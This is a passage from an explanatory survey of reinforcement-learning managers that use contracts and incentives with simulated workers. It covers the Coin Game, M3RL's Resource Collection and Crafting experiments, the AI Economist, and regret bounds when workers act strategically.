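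Ivanov and colleagues also tested their method with two workers in the Coin Game. A red player and a blue player move around a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps, collecting red and blue coins. Each player gets a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour. The players do best overall if each leaves the other's coins alone, but a self-interested player takes them anyway. The manager tries to maximise the players' combined reward while paying as little as possible. The manager can see everything the players do, so this experiment does not test hidden action.

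With two players, the manager also has to consider how each responds to the other. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. If the manager adds 1 to each player's payoff when both cooperate, neither gains by defecting alone. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and the players may get stuck there, as in the Stag Hunt. If the manager also promises 2 to a lone cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the other player does. The manager doesn't have to pay this 2 if both cooperate.

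The manager in the Coin Game learned payments meant to work this way. As a shortcut, Ivanov and colleagues trained it with players that either followed all its recommendations for an episode or ignored them all. They then tested it on new players that learned from scratch and could choose any action.

The new players followed the manager's recommendations in 80 to 90% of states, and their combined reward was close to that of players trained to maximise the joint total. The subsidy was a little over 30% of the combined reward. Ivanov and colleagues also tested a hand-written rule that spent the same share but always paid out a fixed proportion. It produced a much lower combined reward because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others.

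The method did worse in a smaller game, with a 3-by-3 grid and 20 steps. The new players fell short of the best combined reward and did no better than under the fixed-proportion rule. They found policies that earned them 5 to 10% more than following the recommendations, possibly because of the training shortcut. When Ivanov and colleagues gave the players an extra 10% of the combined reward, the players reached the best result. The fixed-proportion rule still fell short with the same increase. The problem did not show in the training results and appeared only when new players were free to look for better policies.

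### Contracts that agents propose to each other

Agents can also make contracts without a manager. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract and any of the others can veto it. The contract moves reward between the agents, so the group needs no outside subsidy.

In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. Suppose they agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 1.5. If only one defects, both end up with −1.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. Both accept the contract because they get −1 with it and −2 without it, and nobody pays the fine because both cooperate. Limited liability would forbid this contract, since agents can't be made to pay for bad behaviour.

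Christoffersen and colleagues proved that when everyone can see the whole game and the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the total reward. However, the proposer takes the entire gain, because it can offer the others a deal no better for them than refusing. The proof also requires a single proposer, because with two or more the total reward may not be maximised. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) reports a similarly uneven split among learning agents. When a simulated professor could charge a recruiter for information about students, the professor's average utility rose to 0.55 and the recruiter's fell to 0.02.

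In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans the river, but cleaning earns nothing. Christoffersen and colleagues let one agent propose a contract under which the other agents pay whoever removes waste a set price of up to 0.2 per piece. This gives a self-interested agent a reason to clean while others eat. Standard training struggled with four or eight agents, so the researchers first trained the agents under random contracts, then taught them which contracts to propose and accept. The combined reward then matched or exceeded that of a central learner that controlled all the agents. The central learner can fall short of the best possible reward, though, because the number of joint actions makes its task very hard.

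The agents had to learn only the price because the researchers had written the rest of the contract by hand. Ivanov and colleagues' manager also had to learn when to pay. Their fixed-proportion rule was only loosely based on Christoffersen and colleagues' method, so the Coin Game result doesn't show which method is better.

### Mistaken workers and simpler contracts

In all these models, the workers understand the world they act in. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, studied workers with false beliefs about where their actions lead. In small random tasks, a manager that knew both the truth and the worker's beliefs promised larger payments than it would have promised a well-informed worker, but actually paid less and ended up better off. It could do this by attaching payments to outcomes that the worker wrongly thought likely, so the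 worker received less than it expected. The right to refuse a contract doesn't protect a worker from this, because the offer looks acceptable to it.

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, warn that exact optimal contracts can also be opaque and brittle, and recommend looking at linear contracts, which pay the worker a fixed share of what the result is worth. In the one-step example, the manager loses nothing by using a linear contract, because a 64% share of 14/9 is the same bonus of 1. With more possible outcomes, a linear contract may cost the manager more than the optimal one. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) uses learned linear contracts for workers of different types, with fairness as an added aim.

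Linear contracts may also suit managers that delegate work to AI systems. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, consider a worker that secretly chooses which language model to use and how much computation to spend on a task, while the manager sees only the quality of the result. Their theory predicts that the worker switches models when its share of the reward passes a threshold. In simulations based on the performance of real models on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, a manager and a worker that both learned by trial and error ended up close to the predicted equilibrium.

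## How a manager learns to hire workers with contracts

The manager in Mind-aware Multi-agent Management Reinforcement Learning (M3RL) has to learn about its workers' minds while it hires them. Shu and Tian presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019. They use "mind" to mean a worker's preferences, skills and current goal, but not its beliefs.

In M3RL, the manager can see where each worker is and what it does at every step, and the workers lose nothing by making an effort. But the manager can't see why a worker is walking north, whether it would rather be doing something else, or whether it will be able to dig when it gets there. Economists usually call this hidden information, as distinct from the hidden action in the example of the repairman and the machine. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* later studied the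 same problem in a more complicated world, where two agents gather resources, trade them for money and build houses. The manager there can't see the agents' skills or what they own.

### What each side earns

A contract in M3RL consists of a goal, such as digging up a blue item, and a bonus b for reaching it. Each worker also has a utility u for every goal, which is what reaching that goal is worth to it without any payment. When the worker reaches goal g, it receives

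u(g) + b if g is the goal in its contract

u(g) if g is any other goal

The manager has its own value v for each goal. When a worker reaches goal g, the manager receives

v(g) − b if g is the goal in that worker's contract

0 if g is any other goal

The manager's total is the sum of these amounts over all workers and time steps, with later amounts discounted. The manager pays nothing for failed attempts and can't charge a worker for failing. If a worker with a contract for blue items digs up a red one because it prefers red, the manager neither pays nor earns anything.

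At each step, a worker picks the goal with the highest utility, including the bonus for the contracted goal, and decides whether to sign. This choice ignores the worker's abilities. Shu and Tian considered a more sensible rule, in which a worker picks the goal with the highest expected return and so ignores goals it can't reach. They rejected it because real workers may misjudge their skills or lie about them.

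### A worker who likes red and can only dig blue

In Shu and Tian's Resource Collection world, a worker can get a utility of 1 from red items and 0 from blue ones, but only have the skill to dig up blue. Each item is worth 3 to the manager, and the bonus can be 1 or 2.

| Offer | Red is worth | Blue is worth | What the worker does | Manager's gain per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue for 1 | 1 | 1 | could choose either | 2 if it digs blue, otherwise 0 |
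| Blue for 2 | 1 | 2 | digs blue | 1 |
| Red for 1 | 2 | 0 | accepts and never delivers | 0 |

The first offer leaves the worker indifferent between its options, so it may choose red and end up in front of an item it can't dig up. Offering 2 breaks the tie at a cost of 1 per item, much like the nudging that Ivanov and colleagues recommend.

The red contract costs the manager no money, since the manager pays only for deliveries. But it takes up time the worker could have spent producing blue items, at a profit of 1 each. The worker may also keep others from collecting an item, because workers skip any item that another worker is already collecting.

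A worker that took its own skills into account would be cheaper to hire. It would expect to gain nothing from going after red, so it would accept blue for 1 and leave the manager with 2. It would also turn down the red contract, and the manager would learn something about its skills from the refusal. When workers choose by utility alone, signing a contract reveals only a worker's preferences, so the manager can't learn about its skills until it sees whether the worker delivers.

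These workers are easier to deal with than real ones in one respect, because they compare only the goals in front of them and never plan ahead. A worker that would accept a payment of 1 never holds out for 2, even though doing so could bring it better offers later, since the manager remembers what each worker has accepted before.

### The Resource Collection world

Resource Collection has ten items of four types. A worker can move forward, turn left, turn right, collect or stop, but "collect" does nothing if the worker lacks the skill for that type of item. Each worker gets a utility of 1 from its one favourite type and 0 from the others.

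Since the lowest bonus is 1, the manager can earn at most 2 per item and 20 per episode. If it had to pay a bonus of 2 for every item, it could earn at most 10 per episode. Shu and Tian used three settings, which differ in how workers' skills relate to their preferences.

| Setting | What a worker can dig up | Its favourite type |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | up to three types, always including its favourite | stays the same |
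| S2 | one type, which may not be its favourite | stays the same |
| S3 | one type, which may not be its favourite | changes at random every episode |

In S1 the manager can always get something useful from a worker by hiring it for the job it prefers. That doesn't work in S2, where a worker may prefer a job it can't do. In S3 the manager can still remember a worker's skill between episodes, but has to work out the worker's preference in each episode by watching it.

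A team usually has four workers. If each worker's skill in S2 were drawn at random from the four types, only about 9% of teams could dig up all four. Even a perfect manager would then usually have to leave some items in the ground.

Shu and Tian also built a version with more pay levels, in which utilities range from 0 to 3, an item is worth 5 and the bonus can be from 1 to 4. The manager then has to estimate a worker's utility for each type, as well as which type has the highest utility.

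### The Crafting world

Crafting has eight goals, which are to collect four raw materials and craft four items, each item at its own workstation. The recipes have three levels: raw materials, intermediate items and top-level items. The manager earns 10 for each top-level item and nothing for anything else, but it has to pay the bonus for every delivery under contract.

An episode contains enough raw materials for one or two top-level items. The two kinds of item need some of the same materials, so the manager has to choose between them. A manager that starts making both may run out of a shared material and finish neither.

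Each worker gets a utility of 1 from collecting one of the materials and can craft only one type of item. No worker likes crafting, so to get one to its workstation the manager has to offer 2, or offer 1 and hope the worker breaks the tie between crafting and collecting in favour of crafting. An offer of 0 means not hiring the worker, who would then presumably collect its favourite material, which the team may need.

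Whatever the workers collect or make goes into a common inventory, so a worker that can make an intermediate item can use wood that another worker collected on the far side of the map. In the crafting world that Andreas and colleagues built, a single agent had to gather every ingredient itself. Handing over items through the inventory takes no time or effort, which makes specialising more attractive than it would be if a worker had to carry the wood.

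### The workers

In most of the experiments, the workers follow fixed rules. A worker with a collecting goal takes the shortest path to the nearest item of the right type that no other worker is collecting. A worker with a crafting goal goes to the right workstation if it is free, and succeeds only if the worker has the skill and the inventory holds the ingredients.

The manager is then the only one learning, so it avoids most of the non-stationarity that makes learning in a group hard.

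During training, Shu and Tian drew a new team for every episode from a population of 40 workers, with four workers per team in Resource Collection and eight in Crafting. The manager could recognise workers it had employed before. In testing, it had to manage workers from a new population, so it couldn't rely only on memorising what each training worker was good at and had to learn how to discover a new worker's skills.

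### What the manager remembers

The manager keeps a performance history for each worker. This is a table that estimates how likely the worker is to finish a goal within a certain number of steps after signing. It has a separate entry for each combination of goal, bonus and number of steps. Every entry starts at 0. When a contract ends, either because the worker has delivered or because the manager has given it another goal, the manager updates the matching entry:

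new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the worker reached the goal and 0 if it didn't. Starting from 0, an entry rises to 0.1 after one success, 0.19 after two in a row, and 0.65 after ten. It takes 22 to reach 0.9. Entries also depend on the number of steps, so ten deliveries that took different lengths of time count toward several different entries.

The manager forgets at the same rate. If a worker loses a skill, about seven failures in a row will halve the manager's estimate. A plain average over all past contracts would fall much more slowly, because a long record of early successes would outweigh the recent failures.

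Keeping the bonuses separate helps the manager tell a worker that can't do a job from one that wants more money. The worker in the example signs every contract for red, but its entries for red stay at 0 at both bonuses. Its entries for blue rise when the bonus is 2. If they stay at 0 when the bonus is 1, the manager can conclude that the worker can dig blue but has to be paid 2 to do it.

But a 0 may also mean the worker refused the contract or the manager never offered it. Shu and Tian took the idea for the table from the upper confidence bound algorithm, a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. That algorithm counts how often it has tried each machine and gives an advantage to those it has tried least. The performance history has no such count, so the manager needs some other reason to try a worker at an unfamiliar job.

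### Why a record of past movements isn't enough

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) had identified agents in a different way. They trained a neural network to predict what agents in small grid worlds would do next. One part of the network summarised an agent's behaviour in past episodes, and the researchers called this summary the agent's character. A second part summarised its behaviour so far in the current episode, and a third combined the two summaries to make the prediction.

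Their simplest experiment shows how such a network uses what it has learned about a whole population. Each agent chose among five actions at random, with its own fixed probabilities. In one population, nearly every agent had one action that it almost always took. If an agent from that population has moved left once, the best estimate is about a 96% chance that it will move left again next time. In another population, agents spread their choices much more evenly, so the same observation raises the probability only from 20% to 25%. A network trained on 1,000 agents from one population learned to predict that population's actions almost as well as possible.

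Rabinowitz and colleagues' network predicted agents' behavior without influencing it, but a manager's decisions affect what its records contain. If it has sent a worker to dig blue in each of the last 20 episodes, the records of those episodes contain 20 similar walks to blue items and no evidence about whether the worker can dig yellow. A record of only recent episodes would omit a few successes with yellow from long ago, but the performance history would still include them. Shu and Tian's experiments compared the two kinds of record directly, and the performance history worked much better.

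### Watching what workers do now

The performance history covers past contracts. To follow what a worker is doing in the current episode, the manager uses a neural network called the mind tracker. At each step, the network takes in the worker's position, surroundings and last action, along with the contract the worker had at the time. It carries a summary of these inputs forward to the next step.

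The summary consists of 128 numbers. The manager turns the worker's performance history into another 128 numbers, each between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two sets entry by entry. The history can therefore weaken some parts of the summary more than others, so the manager may treat the same movement differently in two workers with different records.

Shu and Tian trained the mind tracker by having it predict each worker's next action. For every action that a worker took, the loss, which training tries to reduce, was

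loss = −log(probability that the tracker gave to that action)

The loss is 0.11 if the tracker gave the worker's action a probability of 90%, and 1.61 if it gave the action 20%. Suppose a worker has a contract for blue but turns towards a red item. If the tracker predicted that the worker would go straight to the blue item, the loss is large, and training changes the network to give such a turn a higher probability for similar workers.

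This training gives the manager something to learn from at every step, whereas payments and deliveries are rare. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the manager what a worker wants, because the manager can see the worker's actions. In S3, the manager can learn a worker's preference only by watching the worker, because past preferences don't predict the current one.

The training only requires the 128 numbers to help predict actions and choose contracts, so nothing makes them correspond to preferences, skills or intentions. Rabinowitz and colleagues deliberately took the same approach. They argued that people understand one another without knowing how each other's brains work, and that this understanding should be judged by how useful it is for prediction and planning.

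### Choosing a goal and a bonus

A manager has to consider the whole team when it chooses each worker's contract. For example, if one worker is already digging the last blue item, there's no point in sending another to it. The manager therefore averages the information about all the workers into a single description of the team. It then chooses each worker's contract using both this description and the description of that worker.

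Averaging lets the same network handle teams of any size, because the average is the same length however many descriptions go into it. But it loses some information. A team with one worker that digs blue and one that digs red may have the same average as a team with two of each.

The manager uses one policy to choose the goal and another to choose the bonus. Crafting has eight goals and three bonuses, which make 24 possible contracts for each worker. With eight workers, there are about 110 billion possible sets of contracts. The manager chooses for each worker separately, and chooses the goal separately from the bonus, so each choice is among only eight goals or three bonuses. The manager that Sreenivas and Larson trained had a single worker and only 21 possible payment shares to choose from.

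Splitting the decision has a drawback, because the right bonus depends on the goal and the bonus policy doesn't take the newly chosen goal as an input. The worker in the example needs a bonus of 2 to dig blue, but 1 would be plenty for a job it likes. The bonus policy gets the same information as the goal policy, so the two can learn to match when the choice of goal is predictable. While the manager is still undecided between two goals, it's more likely to offer the wrong bonus for the one it picks.

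### How the manager improves its choices

Shu and Tian trained the manager with a form of actor-critic learning, the method that Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used to play video games. The actor is the policy. The critic is an estimate V of the return that the agent can expect from its current position. After each choice, the method changes the policy by an amount proportional to

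∇ log π(choice) × (R − V)

Here ∇ log π(choice) is the direction of change that makes the choice more likely, and R is the return that followed. The difference R − V is the advantage. If the manager expected a return of 8 and got 11, the advantage is 3, and the contracts it offered become more likely. A return of 6 would give an advantage of −2 and make them less likely.

The method also adds a small reward for keeping the policy's entropy high, so that the manager doesn't settle too early on always making the same choice. Mnih and colleagues found that this improved exploration. In M3RL the weight on this reward is 0.01.

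Every worker's contract gets the same advantage, which measures how well the whole team did. This brings back the credit assignment problem, because a useless contract gets credit when the rest of the team does well. Over many episodes, the useless contract appears with bad results as often as with good ones, so the errors tend to cancel out, but learning takes longer.

### Counting deliveries and payments separately

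Shu and Tian based the critic on the successor representation, an idea that Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016) had combined with neural networks in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*. They thought that predicting only the manager's total profit would give the manager too little information, since the same profit can come from many combinations of deliveries and payments.

A successor representation splits a prediction of future reward into two parts: how often the agent expects to visit each state, with later visits discounted, and the reward in each state. Multiplying the two for each state and adding up the results gives the expected return. The agent can learn where it is likely to go even if none of those places has a reward. When Kulkarni and colleagues raised the reward at the end of a maze from 1 to 3, their agent could correct its estimate by changing only the reward part.

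Shu and Tian replaced visits to states with events that matter to a manager. Φ(goals) is a list of how many times the manager expects workers to reach each contracted goal from now on. Φ(bonuses) is a list of how many times it expects to pay each bonus. Both lists discount later events. The value is then

V = v · Φ(goals) − w · Φ(bonuses)

where v lists what each goal is worth to the manager, w lists the sizes of the bonuses, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. If the manager in Resource Collection expects eight deliveries, and expects to pay 1 for four of them and 2 for the rest, then leaving out the discount,

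V = 3 × 8 − (1 × 4 + 2 × 4) = 12

This matters most in Crafting. Suppose a team needs three materials and one intermediate item to make a top-level item. The manager pays 1 for each material, because it has found workers who like collecting them, and 2 for the intermediate item. If the team makes the intermediate item but not the top-level one, the manager has spent 5 and earned nothing, so V is −5. A manager that hires nobody has a V of 0, so profit alone ranks a team that nearly succeeded below no team at all.

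The separate counts show that the team made four successful deliveries. One more delivery would bring in 10 for a bonus of 2, turning the loss of 5 into a profit of 3. Because the manager learns to predict each count, the network gets a training signal whenever a worker delivers wood, even though wood is worth nothing by itself.

None of this changes the manager's reward. An intermediate item still adds nothing to V, and the advantage still depends only on profit. But the network computes the two lists from the same description of the team that it uses to choose contracts, so learning to predict deliveries should also improve the information the manager uses to make offers.

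### Giving a worker time to show what it can do

To find out what workers can do, the manager has to try them at jobs that don't look promising. The usual method, ε-greedy exploration, makes a random choice with a small probability ε at every step. This suits an agent that is learning to move, but it disrupts contracts. With ε at 0.1, a 20-step job has only about a 12% chance of finishing without a random interruption, so most trials would fail even if the worker had the skill.

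At the start of an episode, Shu and Tian's manager gives each worker a random goal with probability ε, and the worker keeps that goal for the whole episode. A worker that hasn't reached the goal by the end probably can't do it or doesn't want to. The manager can still vary the bonus, which helps it tell a lack of skill from a lack of interest.

With ε at 0.1, a team of four has at least one such worker in 34% of episodes, and a team of eight in 57%. The rest of the team works as normal, so each trial loses one worker's output for one episode. The manager has to keep running trials for as long as workers may join, leave or change, because otherwise it would never notice that a worker had learned a new skill.

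Shu and Tian also protected ordinary contracts by setting a minimum time for which each had to stay unchanged. In Resource Collection this was one step, so the manager could correct a bad assignment immediately or give a worker a new job as soon as it finished the last one. In Crafting it was ten steps. A worker there may have to wait for others to deliver ingredients, and a manager that could reassign it at every step might do so just before the ingredients arrived.

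### A loan to cover the early losses

Crafting presents one more difficulty at the start of training. The manager knows nothing about the recipes, so most of the work it pays for leads nowhere. Suppose it spends 5 on materials and an intermediate item, as above, and the team completes a top-level item one time in twenty. Its average result is

0.05 × (10 − 2) − 5 = −4.6

A manager that offers every worker 0 earns nothing but also pays nothing, so a manager that learns from its profits will learn to stop hiring. Once it stops, it will never discover that a better-organised team could make money.

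Shu and Tian solved this with what they call a loan, which treats all payments as zero for a fixed number of episodes at the start of training. The same unsuccessful hiring then averages 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is better than hiring nobody. The manager keeps hiring, finds out which contracts lead to top-level items, and learns to economise once payments count. Resource Collection doesn't need a loan, because every item a worker delivers there makes an immediate profit.

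The word "loan" is a little misleading. Shu and Tian subtract the payments when they report the manager's actual results, and they compare this subtraction to repaying the loan. But the debt never affects what the manager learns, so during training the money is a gift. A real firm copying the method would need an investor willing to fund a long period of trial and error.

Andreas and colleagues had dealt with late rewards in their own crafting world by starting the agent on two-stage tasks and moving it to longer ones once its average reward on every task so far had reached 0.8 out of 1. The agent also practised more on the tasks it did worst at. This approach needs short tasks that carry their own reward. In Shu and Tian's version, the shortest rewarded task is making a complete top-level item, so they made the early attempts free instead of shorter.

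## What the contract experiments found

The manager that Shu and Tian trained in 2018 eventually earned about as much as one given every worker's skills and preferences from the start, both in Crafting and in all three settings of Resource Collection. They trained each manager five times, with teams of four or eight drawn from the population of 40 workers, and then tested it on workers it had not encountered before.

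### Six other managers

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Shu and Tian compared it with six alternatives.

| Manager | Difference from the full method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No successor representation | Predicts only total profit | Learned almost nothing in Crafting |
| No action prediction | Gets no training in predicting workers' next moves | Much worse in S3, almost nothing in Crafting |
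| Step-by-step exploration | May give a worker a random goal at any step | Worse, mainly in S3 and Crafting |
| Recent movements | Identifies workers from their last 20 episodes instead of the performance history | Extremely slow in Resource Collection, nothing in Crafting |
| Bandit | Treats each worker as a separate set of slot machines | Worse in every setting |
| Known types | Has each worker's true skills and preferences | About the same |

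The largest losses came from removing action prediction in S3, where the manager has to infer preferences from movements, and from removing either action prediction or the successor representation in Crafting, where profit comes late. Removing either one in Crafting stopped nearly all learning, so neither could replace the other.

The comparison with recent movements is harder to interpret because it changes two things at once. The performance history covers more than 20 episodes, and it lists successes and failures in a compact table, whereas the same information has to be extracted from a long record of steps when recent movements are used. A table covering only the last 20 episodes would have separated the two explanations.

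The bandit was a fairly weak baseline. It learned which combination of goal and bonus worked best for each worker, but it ignored where the worker was standing and what the rest of the team was doing. A contract for wood is useful only if other workers finish the item, and a method that considers one worker at a time can't plan for that. A stronger baseline would have been a hand-written manager that tried each worker at each job and then calculated the best assignment.

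### When the workers change

After 100,000 episodes of training, Shu and Tian also changed workers' skills drastically, without telling the manager whose skills had changed or when. Some of these changes made new types of item available in Resource Collection, and in Crafting they forced the team to switch to a different top-level item. After the changes, the manager that gave a few workers a random goal for a whole episode learned faster and ended up earning more than the one that explored step by step. Moderate changes had little effect on the first manager.

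In another test, new workers replaced 75% of the team every 2,000 episodes (three workers out of four, or six out of eight). The full method earned slightly less than the manager that already knew the workers' types, because it kept spending some of its workers' time on trials. The step-by-step explorer never caught up, although it had done about as well with a fixed population. The choice of exploration method therefore mattered most when the manager had to keep learning about new workers.

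Two thousand episodes is a lot of experience, although Shu and Tian describe the adaptation as quick. A human manager who ran one project a week would need about 38 years to complete that many. With a 10% chance of a trial in each episode, a new worker would get about 200 trials before the next replacement, or 50 for each type of item in Resource Collection and 25 for each goal in Crafting.

The manager also coped with team sizes it hadn't trained with. Earnings rose with the number of workers and then levelled off, because a map holds only ten items. With small teams, the full method earned more than the manager with known types. That manager had extra information and could have done at least as well, so it hadn't learned to make the best use of what it knew, and its score is only a rough guide to the best possible result.

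When Shu and Tian added walls that the manager had never seen in training, earnings fell most in S3. A worker walking around a wall may be heading away from the item it prefers, so its movements are weaker evidence of its preference, and in S3 the manager has no other evidence.

The rule-following workers always take the shortest path, so another experiment replaced some of their actions with random ones. Earnings hardly changed with up to about 20% random actions. Above that they fell further, and in Crafting very erratic workers might never finish a top-level item within the time limit. The managers in this experiment had trained with erratic workers, so it shows that a manager can learn to manage them, but not that a manager trained with reliable workers could do so.

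### Contract length and pay levels

Shu and Tian found that shorter minimum contract lengths worked better in Resource Collection and longer ones in Crafting. In Crafting, a manager that ends a contract before the ingredients arrive also misjudges the worker's skill.

Interdependent work may call for longer contracts, but the two worlds also differ in team size, number of goals and how often the manager is rewarded, and these differences could explain the result too. A version of Crafting without the dependencies would have tested the idea directly. The manager also didn't work out the right contract length itself, so anyone using the method in a new world would have to do that first.

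The full method's lead over the alternatives grew when there were more levels of pay. This makes sense, because a manager that doesn't know what workers want can always offer the highest bonus, and doing so costs more when there are more levels. In the basic version of Resource Collection, always offering the highest bonus halves the most a manager can earn, from 20 per episode to 10. In the version with more levels, a manager that always paid the top bonus of 4 would still earn at most 10, but one that found workers willing to accept 1 for every item would earn 40. In Crafting, the extra levels raised the number of possible contracts for each worker from 24 to 40.

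### Workers that had learned their jobs

In one experiment, Shu and Tian replaced the rule-following workers in Resource Collection with 40 workers trained by reinforcement learning. They trained ten workers for each of the four item types, starting each worker from a different random point. All the workers could use the "collect" action, but each had learned to pursue only one type of item. The population therefore had roughly the same mix of skills as S2 but much more varied behaviour.

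The manager took longer to learn with these workers, because they were less predictable and less rational, but it gradually reached a comparable reward. This is evidence that the method doesn't depend on workers following one particular set of rules. But the workers had trained before they were paired with the manager, using randomly chosen payments rather than offers from a manager that was learning about them. They therefore had no opportunity to learn that changing their behaviour might bring a better contract later. There was no equivalent test in Crafting, where the workers depend on one another.

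### What the experiments leave out

The most serious limitation is that none of the workers in these experiments could act strategically. A worker that would dig up blue items for a bonus of 1 could refuse until the manager offered 2, and its record would look the same as that of a worker that really needs 2. The manager would then keep paying 2, which halves its profit on each blue item.

The manager also sees every worker's movements and always knows whether a worker has reached its goal. Few employers have either advantage. A quarry owner, for example, may see only a pile of stone at the end of the day, some of it cracked, and have to guess who cut it. In M3RL an item is either in the inventory or not, so work doesn't vary in quality and a worker can't get paid by making unfinished work look finished. If the manager mistook one failure in ten for a success, it would pay for those failures,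 and its recorded success rate for a worker with no skill would settle at about 0.1 instead of 0.

Workers' skills in M3RL don't improve with practice and change only when the researchers change them, so the manager never has to decide whether to give a job to a beginner who might become good at it. *From Novice to Expert* (2026) studies the case where each worker's performance rises along an unknown curve and then levels off. Its method divides a limited budget among the workers while checking whether each one's performance has levelled off.

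Shu and Tian report most of their results as learning curves, with few exact figures, so the paper supports the ranking of the methods more firmly than the size of the differences between them. No independent replication appears to have been published. The code is still available in Facebook Research's *M^3RL* repository, which has been read-only since August 2021, but it needs a long-outdated version of the PyTorch library (0.3.1).

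Shu and Tian called the work a proof of concept. They argued that a manager that learns from experience can deal with hidden skills, monitoring and incentives together, without being given a formula for how workers behave. Economists usually study these problems separately, in models where nothing changes over time, and often assume that they know the workers' utilities and how workers make decisions. Mechanism design, which looks for rules that lead people to reveal their preferences truthfully, doesn't usually deal with differences in skill.

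Starting without assumptions about workers is a real advantage for the manager, but a limited one, because the simulated workers are alike in important ways. They all choose goals by the same rule, their utilities stay within a fixed range, and a high enough bonus is always available to persuade them. The manager learns these regularities in training, and the new workers it meets in testing share them. Contract theory also offers guarantees that M3RL lacks, such as the proof by Ivanov and colleagues that their procedure finds an equilibrium when a task has a fixed end. Shu and Tian go too far when they write that mechanism design ignores sequential decisions. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) cites work from 2013 and 2014 on repeated dealings with people who plan ahead.

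### When the workers learn too

Training a manager and its workers at the same time brings back non-stationarity, because each side keeps adapting to the other. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained both together, using a planner that set income taxes instead of contracts. Four or ten agents gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses over ten tax years of 100 steps each. The planner could see their trades but not their skills.

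To keep training stable, Zheng and colleagues introduced the cost of labour gradually and exposed the agents to random tax rates before the planner started to learn. They worried that early losses would discourage exploration, much as early wage bills did for the manager in Crafting. With four agents, the planner's taxes raised a measure of average welfare by more than 8% compared with taxes set by a well-known formula from tax theory.

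The agents also learned to avoid tax, a response that a simulation with fixed workers would miss. The planner had set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with lower rates just above. As an invented example, if the rate were 50% in that range and zero elsewhere, an agent that earned 150 coins a year would pay 111 over two years. If it earned 300 in one year and nothing in the next, it would pay 60.5. High earners learned to shift income between years in this way, and the planner's taxes still did better than the alternatives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of tax systems depends on the measure of welfare and on agents having no responses beyond the actions in the simulation. For example, they couldn't emigrate.

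A manager that offers incentives can also learn alongside its workers. In *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives*, Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville (2024) simulated three factories that bought parts from two suppliers, a cheap one with little capacity and an expensive one with more. Each factory preferred the cheap supplier, but when they all used it, deliveries were late and all three lost out. The manager learned to subsidise purchases while the factories learned what to buy. The factories shifted some orders to the expensive supplier, and their average score before subsidies rose from 0.505 to 0.617 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. The subsidies came to only about 0.008. Results varied about three times as much between runs as without a manager, and Akatsuka and colleagues warn that cleverer agents might exploit the manager.

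*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* reports a less encouraging result for a manager that, like the one in M3RL, seeks only its own profit. The manager offered two workers the same share of what they produced, and all three learned from scratch. In the Coin Game, the combined earnings of everyone involved were 44.6 with no manager and 45.5 when the workers always received two thirds. Combined earnings fell to 3.4 when the manager maximised only its own profit, but were 45.5 when it also tried to keep everyone's wealth equal.

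Such a manager can cut pay to nothing before the workers have learned to refuse bad offers, leaving them no reason to work. To prevent this, the researchers made the manager learn more slowly than the workers, but a share that barely covers the workers' costs still gives them little reason to explore and improve. A selfish manager did no harm in M3RL because the workers already knew their jobs, had no costs and couldn't become less willing to work. The experiments also differ in that M3RL's manager could offer each worker a different contract.

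None of these experiments included a worker that deliberately misled the manager about what it wanted, but there is theory on the subject. Güçlü and colleagues consider a manager that repeatedly estimates one worker's hidden type from noisy observations of what the worker does. The worker knows how the manager learns. Apart from a constant, its cost in each round is

D m² + q (z − z*)²

where m is how far the worker departs from its best immediate response, z is the manager's current estimate, and z* is the estimate that would suit the worker best. D and q are positive constants. Misleading the manager therefore costs something now and may bring better treatment later.

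They measure the manager's regret, which is how much worse it does in total than if it had known the worker's type. Let T be the number of rounds and C a limit on how much the worker spends on deception, measured by the expected total of D m². In the worst case, the lowest regret the manager can achieve grows in proportion to

max { log T, min { C, T } }

If the worker never deceives, regret grows with log T, so going from 100 rounds to 10,000 only doubles it. If the worker's budget for deception grows in proportion to the number of rounds, regret does too, and the manager's average loss per round never shrinks. This happens because a manager that can tell two types of worker apart will treat them differently, which gives one type a reason to imitate the other. A little deception can also help the manager if its learning method is biased and the deception happens to offset that bias.

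The manager can do better under other assumptions. *Learning to Lead* (2025) describes a way to learn how to pay a strategic worker whose type and actions are both hidden. The manager's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds bring only about twice the regret. The method covers only one worker, and extending it to several, who might compete or cooperate, remains an open problem. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) notes that some assumption about how workers respond is unavoidable, because without one the manager's regret must grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

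Many researchers still keep the workers fixed. Sreenivas and Larson trained their worker first, then froze it while the manager learned over 3,000 episodes what share to pay. In *History Matters* (2026), agents learn when to delegate, but how each one carries out a task is fixed in advance, and everyone knows what the others can do. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains managers and workers together, but on a collective reward, so the workers have no interests of their own for a manager to overcome.

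## Managers that set goals or give advice to willing workers

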